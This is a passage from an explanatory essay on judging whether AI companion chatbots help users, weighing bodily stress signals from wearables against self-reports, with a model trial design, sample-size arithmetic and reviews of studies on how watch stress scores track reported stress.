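Several bodily signals together might identify an emotion even if one alone is ambiguous. Fear, for example, could have its own distinctive combination of pulse, sweat and breathing. *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?* (Siegel, Sands and colleagues, 2018) looked for such patterns in 202 laboratory studies with 8,443 participants. The studies induced emotions with methods such as films, memories and insults, and measured how the body changed from baseline. The table gives effect sizes (d) for three of the measures, with asterisks marking statistically significant changes.

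| Emotion | Heart rate | Brief rises in skin conductance | HRV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 0.52* | 0.45* | −0.18 |
| Fear | 0.49* | 0.61* | 0.45 |
| Sadness | 0.36* | 0.45* | −0.02 |
| Happiness | 0.33* | 0.50* | 0.19 |
| Disgust | 0.07 | 0.48* | 0.09 |
| Neutral material | 0.21 | 0.15 | −0.09 |

No physiological change was specific to one emotion. Happiness and sadness, which someone judging a chatbot needs to tell apart, raised heart rate by almost the same amount. HRV, which many wearable scores rely on, showed no reliable change for any emotion. But few studies had measured it (the figure for sadness rests on 93 people), so this is weak evidence of no effect.

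Siegel and colleagues then used a pattern-recognition program to sort 241 sets of results into the five emotions and neutral, based on all the measures at once. It classified 76 correctly, or 31.5%. Because 75 of the 241 sets came from anger, labeling every set "anger" would have been correct 31.1% of the time.

A complete set of recordings from individuals might reveal more evidence for fingerprints than this test did, because the program worked with averages from whole studies and the researchers had to estimate many missing values. Defenders of fingerprints also argue that laboratories can't produce emotions as intense as those in ordinary life, according to *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*.

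Siegel and colleagues prefer another explanation, which is that the body prepares for action and different actions place different demands on the heart. An angry person can shout, cry or freeze, for example. Results for a single emotion did vary widely. For fear, about 83% of the variation in heart-rate results was beyond what chance would produce.

*A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* sorted brain-imaging studies into five emotions with 66% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. This limits the case against physiological measures, since emotions may well differ in the brain even if they differ little in the pulse or the skin. But a watch records only those last two. The model also assumed that all five emotions were equally common, which is a reasonable assumption for a test but not for daily life.

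*The Psychobiology of Stress* rejects the idea of one uniform stress response. People who see a situation as a threat respond differently from people who see it as a challenge, and lack of control and negative judgement by others also have their own effects. These differences are probably the most promising basis for a bodily measure of how a conversation went, and they are consistent with the large cortisol response to a hostile panel. But the response depends on how the person sees the situation, and the usual way to find that out is to ask the person.

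### What it would mean for a chatbot to help

So far "helped" has meant "felt better". Philosophers disagree about whether feeling better is all there is to well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* defines a person's well-being as what is ultimately good *for* that person. Most philosophers divide theories of well-being into three kinds, a division that *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well Being* traces to Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In hedonistic theories, well-being depends on how pleasant a life is. In desire-fulfilment theories, it depends on whether people get what they want. In objective list theories, it depends on goods such as friendship and knowledge, which benefit people whatever their attitude to them.

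A lonely man might talk to an AI companion every evening. He enjoys it, and his pulse is slow during the conversations. He would like to have friends, but after six months he hasn't made any.

| Account of well-being | The companion helped if | Bodily measures could show | His own report could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasant experience | His life is more pleasant than it would have been | Roughly how aroused he is, but hardly how pleasant it feels | How pleasant it feels, if he answers honestly |
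| Getting what one wants | He gets more of what he wants | Little, unless he wants something bodily such as better sleep | What he wants, and whether he thinks he has it |
| Objective goods | He has more friendship, knowledge and so on | Health, if health is on the list | How his friendships seem to him, though he may be wrong |

The case for self-report is strongest under hedonism. Jeremy Bentham, the classic hedonist, valued a pleasure by its intensity and duration, so short ratings several times a day would fit his view better than one questionnaire about the past month. A well-known objection to Bentham is that eating a hamburger, reading Shakespeare and playing water polo don't seem to share any single feeling of pleasantness. If that is right, there is less reason to expect a single bodily sign of pleasure.

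Under a desire theory, a person is better off when what he wants actually happens. Suppose the man wants his sister to forgive him, and she has done so without telling him. He is better off on this theory, though neither a questionnaire nor a wristband would register any change. Both might register an improvement if he wanted to be loved and wrongly believed that the companion loved him, even though his desire would be unmet. His report is still the best evidence of what he wants, but not always of whether he has got it.

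In the thought experiment known as the experience machine, a person can be plugged into a machine that gives them any experiences they like for the rest of their life. Many people say they would refuse, because they want to actually do things and have friends, not just have the experience of these things. Someone in the machine would rate their life highly on a questionnaire, and could have a calm pulse too. If something is missing from that life, adding a bodily measure would not reveal it.

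The man's own report can't settle every question about whether the companion helped. Where it falls short, the remedy is usually to look at what he does, such as whether he has joined anything, whom he sees, and whether he rang his sister. Bodily measures are the better evidence when the benefit in question is itself physical, such as better health or sleep.

### Can an algorithm trained on people's reports overrule them?

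Developers often use self-reports to build the algorithms behind stress scores. Volunteers wear the sensor for a few weeks and rate their stress several times a day. The algorithm learns which combinations of sensor readings went with high stress ratings, and the developers then test it on ratings it wasn't trained on. If it matches 80% of them, they call it 80% accurate.

In that test, every disagreement between the algorithm and a volunteer counts as the algorithm's mistake. If a company later tells a user "you say you're calm, but our data show that you're stressed", it is treating the same kind of disagreement as the user's mistake. The 80% figure can't justify this, because it was calculated on the assumption that the volunteers were right.

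The argument has a limit, though. If the volunteers carelessly rate their stress sometimes a point too high and sometimes a point too low, the errors tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, and the algorithm may learn the underlying pattern well enough to be more accurate than a single careless rating. But it can't correct an error that all the volunteers share. If they all underreport their stress at work, the algorithm will underestimate it too.

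Developers can also label the recordings by situation instead of by ratings, for example by whether the person faced a hostile or a friendly panel. An algorithm trained this way learns to recognise people facing a hostile panel. Calling what it detects "distress" still requires evidence that the panel distresses people, and much of that evidence is what participants say.

Advocates of bodily measures have a better reply, which is that they can calibrate a device where people's reports are trustworthy and then use it where they aren't. It isn't circular for a doctor to calibrate a pain monitor on patients who are awake and can describe their pain, and then use it on patients under sedation. Similarly, developers could calibrate a stress sensor on ordinary days, when volunteers have no reason to please anyone, and then use it on people who may be too polite to criticize a chatbot.

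For this to work, the signal has to track the feeling in the same way in both settings. The pain monitor fails if the sedative slows the heart. In a conversation with an AI, talking, typing and slow breathing can also change the signal without a change in feeling. An algorithm trained to recognise stress using data from deadlines and crowded trains may have learned to recognise effort instead, in which case it would give a lower score to a chatbot that made people think.

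Developers also can't assume that the link between bodily responses and emotions is stable. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain* notes that the bodily patterns for a given emotion differ from study to study, even when the studies use the same methods, materials and population. Armario and colleagues report that cortisol responses to the Trier test shrink when people take it on five consecutive days, so a calibration from someone's first conversation with a chatbot may not fit the twentieth.

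Researchers could check all this by calibrating the sensor during AI conversations, but they would need trustworthy reports from those conversations to calibrate it against. They might get such reports by asking "how tense are you right now?" instead of "did the chatbot help?", keeping the answers anonymous, and not revealing which chatbot is being tested. If those precautions work, the trial can use the reports directly. The sensor would still be useful when nobody can ask, such as during sleep or in a conversation that a questionnaire would interrupt.

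## The case for combining measures, with a trial design

Researchers at the University of British Columbia (UBC) randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks. Some texted a fellow student they didn't know, some chatted with "Sam", a chatbot designed to act like a caring friend, and the rest wrote a one-sentence journal entry. According to UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), students reported less negative mood after chatting with Sam than after journaling, but chatting with Sam reduced loneliness no more than journaling did. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and about 2% in each of the other groups.

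Sam eased bad moods but not loneliness, and it would be odd to call one of these results the truth and the other an error. Cases like this motivate the third view of ground truth, which is that "helped" covers several questions. No measure can be ground truth for all of them, but a measure can still be good evidence on one. People who hold this view don't have to rank physiological measures above self-report or the reverse, but they do have to say before a trial starts which question each measure will be used to answer.

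### Matching measures to questions

Stress researchers have looked for many years for a single biological sign that someone is under stress, and Crosswell and Lockwood (2020), in *Best practices for stress measurement*, conclude that there isn't one. They advise researchers to settle the question and the period of interest first and only then pick a measure. *Specific challenges of researching stress in the context of quiet political repression* divides the work by question too, with self-report or interviews for feelings and thoughts, observers' coding for behaviour, and hormones and heart measures for bodily activation. For an AI companion, the division might look like this:

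| Question | Measure | Period it covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| How activated was the user during the chat? | Heart rate or skin conductance, compared with rest | Seconds to minutes | Whether the activation felt good or bad |
| Was the conversation a strong social threat? | Salivary cortisol | Roughly the last 15 to 20 minutes | Milder stress |
| How long does the user sleep? | Watch or ring | Each night | Why sleep changed |
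| How does the user feel, and what did the chat mean to them? | Self-report | This moment to the past month | What caused the feeling |
| Does the user have more of a social life? | Records of calls and meetings, reports from friends | Weeks to months | Whether the company is satisfying |

Skin conductance has an advantage in the first row, because asking people to rate their feelings during a conversation would disrupt it. Crosswell and Lockwood report that around 30% of people show no cortisol response even to laboratory stressors, so a flat reading is weak evidence about any one user. In a companion trial, cortisol would mainly be useful for detecting conversations that went badly wrong.

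Crosswell and Lockwood object to a trend towards judging psychological programmes by changes in biological markers, and they want self-report, behaviour and cognitive tests to remain the main outcomes. They argue that people start from very different levels, that nobody knows how reliable many markers are over time or how long the changes last, and that there is little evidence that small changes affect later disease. Better research could fill most of these gaps, so their argument applies to the markers available in 2020 and doesn't rule out using a biological marker as a main outcome in future.

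### Testing several traits by several methods

Giving each measure its own question doesn't show that the measure can answer it. The classic way to check comes from Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They argue that every score mixes the trait a researcher wants to measure with the method used to measure it. Two questionnaires may agree because some people give high ratings to everything, and two readings from one watch may agree because the strap was loose. So researchers should measure at least two traits, each by at least two very different methods, and compare all the correlations. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that two measures don't rise and fall together.)

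Suppose 200 volunteers rate their stress and their sleep, and a watch also scores both. On all four scores, higher means worse. The table gives two invented sets of results.

| Pair of measures | What the pair shares | Support | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported stress and watch stress | Trait | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Reported poor sleep and watch poor sleep | Trait | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Reported stress and reported poor sleep | Method | 0.35 | 0.60 |
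| Watch stress and watch poor sleep | Method | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Reported stress and watch poor sleep | Neither | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Watch stress and reported poor sleep | Neither | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Campbell and Fiske look first for a clear correlation between two methods of measuring the same trait. That correlation should be higher than those between measures that share neither trait nor method, and ideally also higher than those between different traits measured the same way. The "support" column passes all three tests. (They have a fourth, that the traits relate to each other in the same pattern whatever the method, but it needs at least three traits.)

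In the "failure" column, reported stress correlates more strongly with the watch's *sleep* score (0.20) than with its stress score (0.10), so the volunteers' ratings don't support calling the latter a measure of "stress". Reported sleep and the watch's sleep score correlate at 0.45, well above the 0.20 and 0.15 between sleep and stress across the two methods. This suggests that the ratings and the watch both reflect something about sleep, although the method still matters more than the trait. A researcher who had only the questionnaire would conclude from the 0.60 that stress and bad sleep are closely related, when much of that figure may come from how people fill in questionnaires.

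This mistake is easy to make with real data. In a study of 57 people that Campbell and Fiske discuss, attitudes to one's father and to one's boss correlated at 0.64 in interviews, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. But attitudes to the boss in interviews correlated at −0.10 with the same attitudes on a checklist, so the two methods were not measuring the same thing.

Measurement error can also lower correlations. If the true correlation between felt stress and a watch score were 0.6, but only half the variation in the stress ratings and 80% of the variation in the watch scores were real, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.38. Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, criticise the original method for leaving this error in the correlations and for lacking formal statistical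 tests. Their updated version estimates and removes the error, then tests each comparison, but it needs several questions or readings for each trait, so it won't work in a trial that measures stress with one question.

Campbell and Fiske suggest three possible explanations when two methods disagree: neither method works, one of them measures something else, or the trait is not a single thing. The last is a serious possibility for stress. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025), in *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, discuss a "semantic gap", in which the bodily state and the feeling share a name but are different states. They cite a study in which a smartwatch's stress scores stayed raised for some time after vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch may have detected a real bodily response, and the people who said they felt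 fine may also have been right.

### A model trial of a companion app

Suppose a company says its companion app makes lonely adults less lonely. To test this, researchers recruit lonely adults. They include older people who live alone, because the UBC team suspects that isolated people might gain more from an AI companion than students do. For two weeks before the trial, everyone wears a ring that records sleep and physical activity, and answers short questions about mood several times a day. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of four groups. For three months, everyone spends fifteen minutes each evening on their own group's activity.

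| Group | Activity | What comparing the app with it tells researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Companion app | Chats with the companion | – |
| Neutral chatbot | Chats with the same AI model about cooking or history, without affection or personal questions | What the companionship adds |
| Human conversation | Texts another participant, a stranger at first | Whether a person would have done more good |
| Quiet writing | Types about the day and gets no reply | Whether an interactive partner adds anything to writing |

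The comparison with the neutral chatbot matters most for the company's claim, and the UBC trial had no neutral chatbot group. Researchers describe all four activities in the same words, as ways to spend 15 minutes in the evening, and ask people on the first day how much they expect their activity to help. If the companion group expects much more benefit than the others, part of any benefit it reports may come from that expectation.

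All participants sit and type on the same kind of phone for the same length of time. In the UBC trial, one group held conversations while another wrote a single sentence, so Sam's effect on mood may have come partly from the longer task. If the app uses voice, the neutral chatbot should speak too, the human pairs should talk by phone, and the writers should dictate. *Multimodal stress assessment* (Ringgold, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2025) used similar matching in its hostile and friendly versions of the Trier Social Stress Test. The speaking tasks were the same length, the friendly judges asked follow-up questions to keep people talking, and each participant either sat in both versions or stood in both.

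Heart rate and skin conductance need a resting baseline, so in the first and last weeks each person visits a laboratory, sits quietly for ten minutes, does the evening's activity for fifteen minutes, and rests again. The skin electrodes go on the sole of the foot because the hands are busy. Ringgold and colleagues tested people only in the afternoon or early evening, at least three hours after waking. They asked participants to avoid food and hard exercise for at least an hour beforehand and alcohol for a day, and the same rules would suit these visits. The researchers use the readings to compare how activated people are in each kind of conversation, and label them in advance as exploratory.

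The ring records exercise, and participants note alcohol, caffeine, illness and changes of medication. Adjusting the results for all of this could hide a benefit. If the companion persuades people to walk every afternoon and they sleep better for it, an analysis that holds walking constant would remove part of the app's effect. Researchers can safely adjust for activity measured before the trial, but they should leave later records out of the main comparison and use them to explain the result.

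The preregistration, the plan researchers publish before collecting data, includes one bodily outcome. The best candidate is average sleep per night over the last two weeks of the third month. Sleep is valuable in itself, it has time to change over three months, and typing in the evening doesn't disturb a sensor that takes readings at night. Crosswell and Lockwood's checklist for choosing a marker also requires that the marker stay fairly steady in the comparison group and that the expected change be large enough to matter. If average sleep varied between participants with a standard deviation of an hour (an assumed figure), an effect of d = 0.3 would be 18 minutes more sleep a night, which most people would welcome.

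The main outcome is a loneliness questionnaire at three months, because the company's claim is about loneliness. To measure social life, participants record each day whether they met or called anyone, and a friend or relative who doesn't know the group assignment reports how much the participant sees other people. The friend or relative shouldn't see the participant's answers either. In one assessment study that Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, staff and teammates' ratings of a person agreed more with each other than with the person's self-ratings. But the staff had seen the teammates' ratings, which makes their agreement less impressive.

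Researchers repeat the questionnaires and two weeks of sleep recording at six and twelve months. After the third month, participants may continue or stop, and their choice is a useful behavioural measure. In the UBC trial, the students who had texted another student were the most likely to continue, followed by those who had chatted with Sam. Continuing can reflect either benefit or dependence, so researchers interpret it alongside the other measures.

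### How many people the trial needs

The rule of thumb of 16/d² people per group comes from Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-Squared Over D-Squared*. For a result to count as statistically significant at the usual 5% level, the observed difference between two groups has to be about 2 standard errors from zero. For that to happen in 80% of trials, the true difference has to be about 0.84 standard errors larger still, or 2.84 in all. With n people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(2/n), measured in units of the typical spread. So:

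d = 2.84 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.84² / d² ≈ 16/d²

| Smallest effect to detect (d) | People per group | All four groups | Recruits needed if 20% drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | 256 | 320 |
| 0.3 | 178 | 712 | 892 |
| 0.2 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |

For a 90% chance of detecting the effect, Lehr uses 21 instead of 16, which means 234 people per group for an effect of 0.3. The group of human pairs needs more people because two people who text each other every night will affect each other's loneliness, so they don't count as two fully independent cases. If partners' outcomes correlate at 0.1, that group needs about 10% more people, or 196 when the formula uses 16.

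The required sample size depends mostly on the choice of d. *Sample size calculations* (2022) gives a blood pressure example in which the number of people needed per group ranges from 75 to 4,624, depending on which inputs are chosen from the range of earlier results. Researchers can therefore justify almost any size of trial after the fact, so they should choose the smallest effect that would matter to users and explain why. For the companion app, 0.3 is a reasonable compromise. Earlier trials found an average effect of 0.41 on reported stress, but their control groups had no chatbot, and the difference between two chatbots should be smaller. The UBC trial had roughly 99 students per group if the groups were equal. By Lehr's rule, it could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 or more, so Sam may have had an effect on loneliness that was too small for the trial to detect.

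### Deciding in advance how to read disagreement

Measures can disagree and still be accurate, although psychologists usually expect good measures to agree and many treat any disagreement as error. *Principles Underlying the Use of Multiple Informants' Reports* (De Los Reyes, Thomas and colleagues, 2013) describes an example. Parents and teachers often disagreed about which children were disruptive, so researchers watched the children in a laboratory. Children whom only the parents had called disruptive tended to misbehave with a parent, and children whom only the teachers had called disruptive tended to misbehave with an unfamiliar adult. The parents and teachers had accurately reported different behaviour. A later paper by De Los Reyes, *The Operations Triad Model and Youth Mental Health Assessments*, criticises the use of Campbell and Fiske's approach in youth mental health research and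 calls for methods that keep this kind of disagreement.

De Los Reyes and colleagues ask researchers to state before collecting data whether they expect their sources to agree. If the sources then disagree, researchers check whether each one is reliable, whether it relates to other measures as it should, and whether a difference in procedure explains the disagreement. A disagreement counts as information only if it passes these checks and follows a sensible pattern. The framework is about reports from different people, and they leave open whether it extends to comparing reports with heart rates, but it seems to apply well enough to a companion trial.

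"Unchanged" also needs a definition, because a small or noisy trial can easily miss a real change. With 178 people per group, the 95% confidence interval (the range of effects compatible with the data) extends about 0.21 either side of the estimate. If the estimated effect on sleep is zero, the interval runs from −0.21 to 0.21, which rules out an effect of 0.3, so the researchers can report sleep as "unchanged". If the estimate is 0.15, the interval runs from −0.06 to 0.36, which includes 0.3, so they must report the result as "undecided".

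With that settled, the preregistration can fix what each pattern will mean. The patterns below compare the companion app with the neutral chatbot.

| Result | Reading fixed in advance |
|---|---|
| Feels less lonely, sleep unchanged | The app eased loneliness. The researchers claim nothing about sleep or physical health |
| Sleeps longer, loneliness unchanged | The app improved sleep and failed at what the company promised |
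| Better mood after chats, loneliness unchanged at three months | Short-lived relief |
| Feels less lonely but sees fewer people | The app may be replacing company. The researchers report both results and make no overall claim that it helped |
| Calmer body during chats, feels no better | No benefit shown, since slower breathing or boredom could produce the same readings |
| Feels lonelier, sleeps longer | The app made loneliness worse, and the sleep result doesn't cancel that |

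"Feels better, body unchanged" is the pattern most likely to cause disagreement. People who trust bodily measures will suspect that users reported improvement out of politeness, and the company will say that bodily change was never the goal. Under the rule in the first row, the loneliness result stands because loneliness is a feeling, which a sleep sensor doesn't measure. But the researchers still have to check for politeness by comparing what the two chatbot groups expected on the first day and by looking at the friends' reports.

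### Too many outcomes to choose from

The main objection to this approach is that it gives researchers too many chances to find a flattering result. With four outcomes, three comparisons and only two of its three dates, the model trial could produce 24 tests. If the app did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71%. Real outcomes are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but it is still far above 5%. Sensors add to the problem because researchers have to choose which minutes to average and how to treat missing data, and such flexibility is a well-known reason why findings fail to replicate. A company could run all the tests, find one favorable sleep result, and advertise its app as a sleep aid.

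Preregistration solves most of this if it is specific enough. De Calheiros Velozo, Habets and colleagues (2024), in *Designing daily-life research combining experience sampling method with parallel data*, recommend deciding beforehand which stretch of sensor data goes with each questionnaire answer, such as the ten minutes before or after it, and preregistering the analysis code as well as the hypotheses. In the model trial, the main test compares loneliness in the companion and neutral chatbot groups at three months. Sleep is tested once, separately. If the researchers want to count the trial as a success when either test succeeds, they should halve the significance threshold for each to 2.5%. That raises the 16 in Lehr's formula to about 19, and the group size from 178 to 212. The researchers should publish all other results, favourable or not, and label them exploratory.

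Preregistered plans sometimes change. Ringgold and colleagues, for example, changed their analysis on a reviewer's advice and disclosed this in a footnote. Because they had preregistered the original plan, readers can compare the two versions and judge whether the change favored the result the team wanted.

De Los Reyes and colleagues would object that choosing one main outcome treats disagreement from the other measures as error. That is true if researchers use the main outcome to judge whether the app "helped". In the model trial, they use it only to judge whether the app eased loneliness, and they still report a drop in social contact as a bad result.

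Five separate results are of little use to a doctor or relative who needs a single answer about whether to recommend the app. Before assigning participants to groups, researchers could ask each of them what they would most like to change, such as their evenings alone, their sleep or their number of friends. At the end, they could compare how many people in each group got the change they most wanted, judging each change by the measure that suits it. This would give a single figure, although it would depend on the participants' own account of what they wanted.

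## Whether bodily signals agree with what people say

When researchers measure stress in the body and by questionnaire at the same time, the results agree weakly in the laboratory and hardly at all in daily life. This makes it hard to check users' reports about a chatbot against wristband data, because a disagreement is suspicious only if the two normally agree.

Two measures can agree in different ways. They agree on average if both rise when people face a hostile panel, as cortisol and reported anxiety do. They agree between people if those whose cortisol rises most also report the most stress. They agree within a person if someone's readings are higher than usual when they feel more stressed than usual. Agreement on average doesn't guarantee the other kinds. Suppose four people face the panel, their cortisol rises by 4, 6, 8 and 10 units, and their stress ratings rise by 3, 1, 1 and 3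 points. Both measures rise for everyone, but the correlation between them is zero.

### Correlations under laboratory stress

By August 2011, researchers had published 358 studies of the Trier Social Stress Test and its variants. Campbell and Ehlert (2012), in *Acute psychosocial stress*, found 49 that used the standard test or something close to it and reported how feelings related to bodily responses. About 25% of these found a significant correlation between cortisol and felt stress.

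That is well above the 5% that chance alone would produce, and the measures may be correlated even in studies that found no significant result, because small studies often miss weak correlations. If the true correlation were 0.2 everywhere and every study tested 40 people, about 24% of the studies would find a significant result. The 49 studies may also make agreement look better than it is, since researchers who found no correlation had less reason to report that result.

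*Multi-systemic evaluation of biological and emotional responses* (Man, Shao and colleagues, 2022), a later meta-analysis of 61 studies of healthy people, had similar results. It found that cortisol and negative mood were the two most sensitive markers of the stress the test causes, but evidence that the two were correlated was mixed. Cortisol had some association with anxiety. There was also preliminary evidence that faster heart rates were associated with calmer ratings, the opposite of the assumption behind stress monitors.

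Most of these studies asked about mood or anxiety in general, but Ringgold and colleagues used a 24-item questionnaire about the task. In their study, 105 people took the hostile and friendly versions of the Trier test on consecutive days and answered the questionnaire before and after each. The table shows how changes in their answers correlated with their bodily responses to the hostile version. Asterisks mark significant correlations.

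| Part of the questionnaire | Rise in cortisol | Heart rate during the speech | Heart rate during the sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 0.26* | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Self-evaluation ("I reflected about myself") | 0.34* | 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Worry (such as about others' opinions) | 0.28* | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Distress (such as feeling irritated) | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.34* |
| Negative affect (such as feeling sad) | 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
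| Confidence | −0.25 | −0.28* | −0.17 |

With a correlation of 0.26, total score accounts for about 7% of the variation in cortisol response (0.26² ≈ 0.07). Cortisol response was correlated with worry and self-evaluation but almost uncorrelated with feeling sad or irritated, which makes sense if cortisol responds mainly to the threat of being judged. But these figures come from a matrix of 465 correlations, most of them involving facial movements, and about 23 would reach significance by chance if none were real. Ringgold and colleagues also say that the links with worry and self-evaluation need confirming.

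Consumer devices convert bodily signals into scores, which adds another step at which the measurement can depart from what people report. In *Assessing Stress Level Scores Against Wearables-Driven Physiological Measurements*, Rosenbach, Itzkovitch and colleagues (2025) had 60 people rest and do mentally stressful tasks while wearing a Garmin watch and a chest strap. Garmin's stress score differed between rest and stress, but it was only marginally useful for predicting how stressed people said they felt. Heart rate alone was a better predictor.

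### Three months with a watch

Siepe and colleagues made the largest of these comparisons in daily life, following students in the Netherlands for 85 days. The students wore a Garmin watch and answered questions on their phones four times a day, including how far they agreed with "I feel stressed right now" on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers compared each stress rating with the watch's average stress score over the surrounding half hour. They did the same for tiredness, using Garmin's "body battery", a score for the body's remaining energy. For sleep, they compared each morning's rating of sleep quality with the hours of sleep the watch had recorded. All the associations are within-person, so they show whether a student's readings changed when that student's answers changed.

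| Rating | Students | Change in the watch reading when the rating rises by one point | Standardised association | Expected matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stress | 730 | 0.49 points higher, out of 100 | 0.026 | 50.8% |
| Tiredness | 781 | 1.55 points lower, out of 100 | −0.082 | 52.6% |
| Sleep quality | 709 | 20 minutes more sleep | 0.26 | 58.4% |

The last column converts the standardised association, treated as a correlation r, into how often ratings and watch readings would match if each student's ratings and readings were split into high and low halves. A high stress rating with a high stress score is a match, for example. If both ratings and readings follow a bell curve, they match in ½ + arcsin(|r|)/π of cases. Chance alone would give 50%, and the watch's stress score did less than one percentage point better. The percentages are rough because real stress scores don't follow a bell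 curve.

Time of day affected the watch's score far more than felt stress did. The expected increase was about three points when a student's stress rating went from the lowest possible to the highest, and almost 23 points from the morning prompt to the evening one.

Students may differ from one another even when the average is this close to zero. In the statistical model, each student has their own slope (the change in the watch's score for each point of felt stress), and these slopes follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.49 and a standard deviation of 1.29. Zero lies 0.49 / 1.29 = 0.38 standard deviations below the mean, and about 35% of a bell curve lies below that point. So for roughly a third of students, the watch's stress score tended to *fall* as they felt more stressed.

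Press accounts say that a quarter of the students had a negative slope. The article doesn't give that figure, but its graph of the slopes estimated for individual students probably explains why the press figure is lower than 35%. Each student's data are noisy, so the model moves each estimate towards the group average (shrinkage). The estimates on the graph are therefore less spread out than the true slopes, and fewer of them are negative. If their standard deviation were 0.73 instead of 1.29, a quarter would fall below zero. The 35% figure is the better estimate of the share of students whose true slope is negative.

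Most of the negative slopes are close to zero, so neither figure means that the watch gets stress backwards for all those students. Only about 3% of students would have a slope below −2, and a slope of −2 would lower the score by just 12 points across the whole range of ratings.

### Other studies of daily life

Researchers who calculated heart rate variability (HRV) themselves found little better agreement with reported stress, so Garmin's formula may not be to blame. *Alignment Between Heart Rate Variability From Fitness Trackers and Perceived Stress* (Martinez, 2022) reports on 657 office and other information workers who wore a fitness tracker for eight weeks and answered 14,695 prompts about their stress. On average, HRV explained 1% of the variation in their answers. The best result was 2.2%, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.15, and used HRV from the whole period between 8 a.m.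 and 6 p.m.

Weber, Angerer and Apolinário-Hagen (2022), in *Physiological reactions to acute stressors and subjective stress during daily life*, reviewed 104 studies and found more encouraging results. Cortisol was higher at times of stress in 11 of the 25 studies that tested for a direct link, and heart rate in 9 of 17. In some studies people reported how stressed they felt, and in others they reported whether something stressful had happened. As with the Trier studies, a count of significant results shows that some link exists but not how strong it is. The reviewers also judged that most of the studies had a moderate risk of confounding.

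Four studies in the review tested whether heart rate was higher when people found a social interaction more stressful, and none found a link. For blood pressure, four of five studies found one. A conversation with an AI companion is at least somewhat like a social interaction, so heart rate, which most watches record, may be a poor measure of whether the conversation was stressful.

### Random error

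As noted earlier, random error in either measure lowers the correlation between them. The reason is that each score consists of a true value plus some error. If the errors are unrelated to each other and to the true values, they add to the spread of both sets of scores but not to what the two have in common. A correlation is the shared variation divided by the two spreads, so it shrinks:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

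Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than measurement error. We can also rearrange the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. The questionnaire used by Ringgold and colleagues has a reliability of about 0.85. If we assume a reliability of 0.5 for the cortisol response, the observed correlation of 0.26 implies a true correlation of 0.26 / √(0.85 × 0.5), or about 0.40. Changes in questionnaire scores are usually less reliable than the scores themselves, so the true correlation could be higher. Measurement error can explain a good part of the weak agreement in the laboratory.

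It can't do the same for the students' watches. The table assumes that the stress question and the watch's stress score are equally reliable.

| Reliability of each measure | What researchers would observe if the true correlation were 0.5 | True correlation implied by an observed 0.026 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.52 |

Noise could hide a true correlation of 0.5 only if it made up about 95% of each measure. The watch's score is less noisy than that, because time of day alone explained about 13% of its variation, and random noise doesn't vary with time of day. Single questions about stress also seem less noisy than that. Among the workers in Martinez's study, one question about stress correlated at 0.64 with one about anxiety, although some of that correlation may come from people answering both in the same mood.

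Other faults in the measures are systematic. The watches in Siepe and colleagues' study gave a score of 25 or less about 57% of the time, with a cluster at exactly 25, the highest score that Garmin counts as "no stress". The researchers speculate that the company wanted to avoid telling people too often that they were stressed. This clustering loses information about how the body differed from one moment to the next.

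Participants were also seldom stressed, so the sensors had few changes in stress to detect. The students' average rating was 2.43 out of 7, and their study excluded anyone with moderate or severe depression. In Martinez's study, 71% of answers were "no stress at all" or "very little stress", and 5% were "a lot" or "a great deal". The Trier test, by contrast, makes nearly everyone stressed for ten minutes, which is probably one reason laboratory correlations are higher.

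### Timing

Feelings, heart rate and cortisol change at different speeds. Cortisol peaks 20 to 40 minutes after a stressful event begins, while heart rate can return to normal within five minutes of the event ending. A user who reports their feelings half an hour after an argument may still be upset and have high cortisol but a normal pulse, so the measurements can disagree even when all three are correct.

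For cortisol, there is good evidence that the timing of ratings affects how well they agree with bodily signals. Weber and colleagues noticed that the studies linking cortisol to the severity of stress at work, in company or during a current activity asked about the previous 20 minutes at most. Studies that asked about longer periods found no link. Martinez describes a laboratory experiment in which reported stress correlated with heart rate and cortisol when people rated it during the task, but not when they rated it before or after. Ringgold and colleagues took their ratings before and after the task, so they may have underestimated the agreement.

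Timing does not explain the weak association between watch scores and reported stress. Siepe and colleagues repeated their analysis with 15 time windows, averaging the watch's score over periods from 15 minutes to four hours, placed before, around or after each prompt. The slope ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points, so the association was tiny even with the best window.

In a follow-up with 327 of the same workers, Martinez's team asked at 4 p.m. when the most stressful part of the day had started and ended. HRV from that period explained 2.2% of the variation in stress, while HRV from the whole working day explained 3.2%. If timing were the main problem, HRV from the stressful period should have predicted stress better. People may have misremembered the times, but such errors seem unlikely to hide a strong link between HRV and stress.

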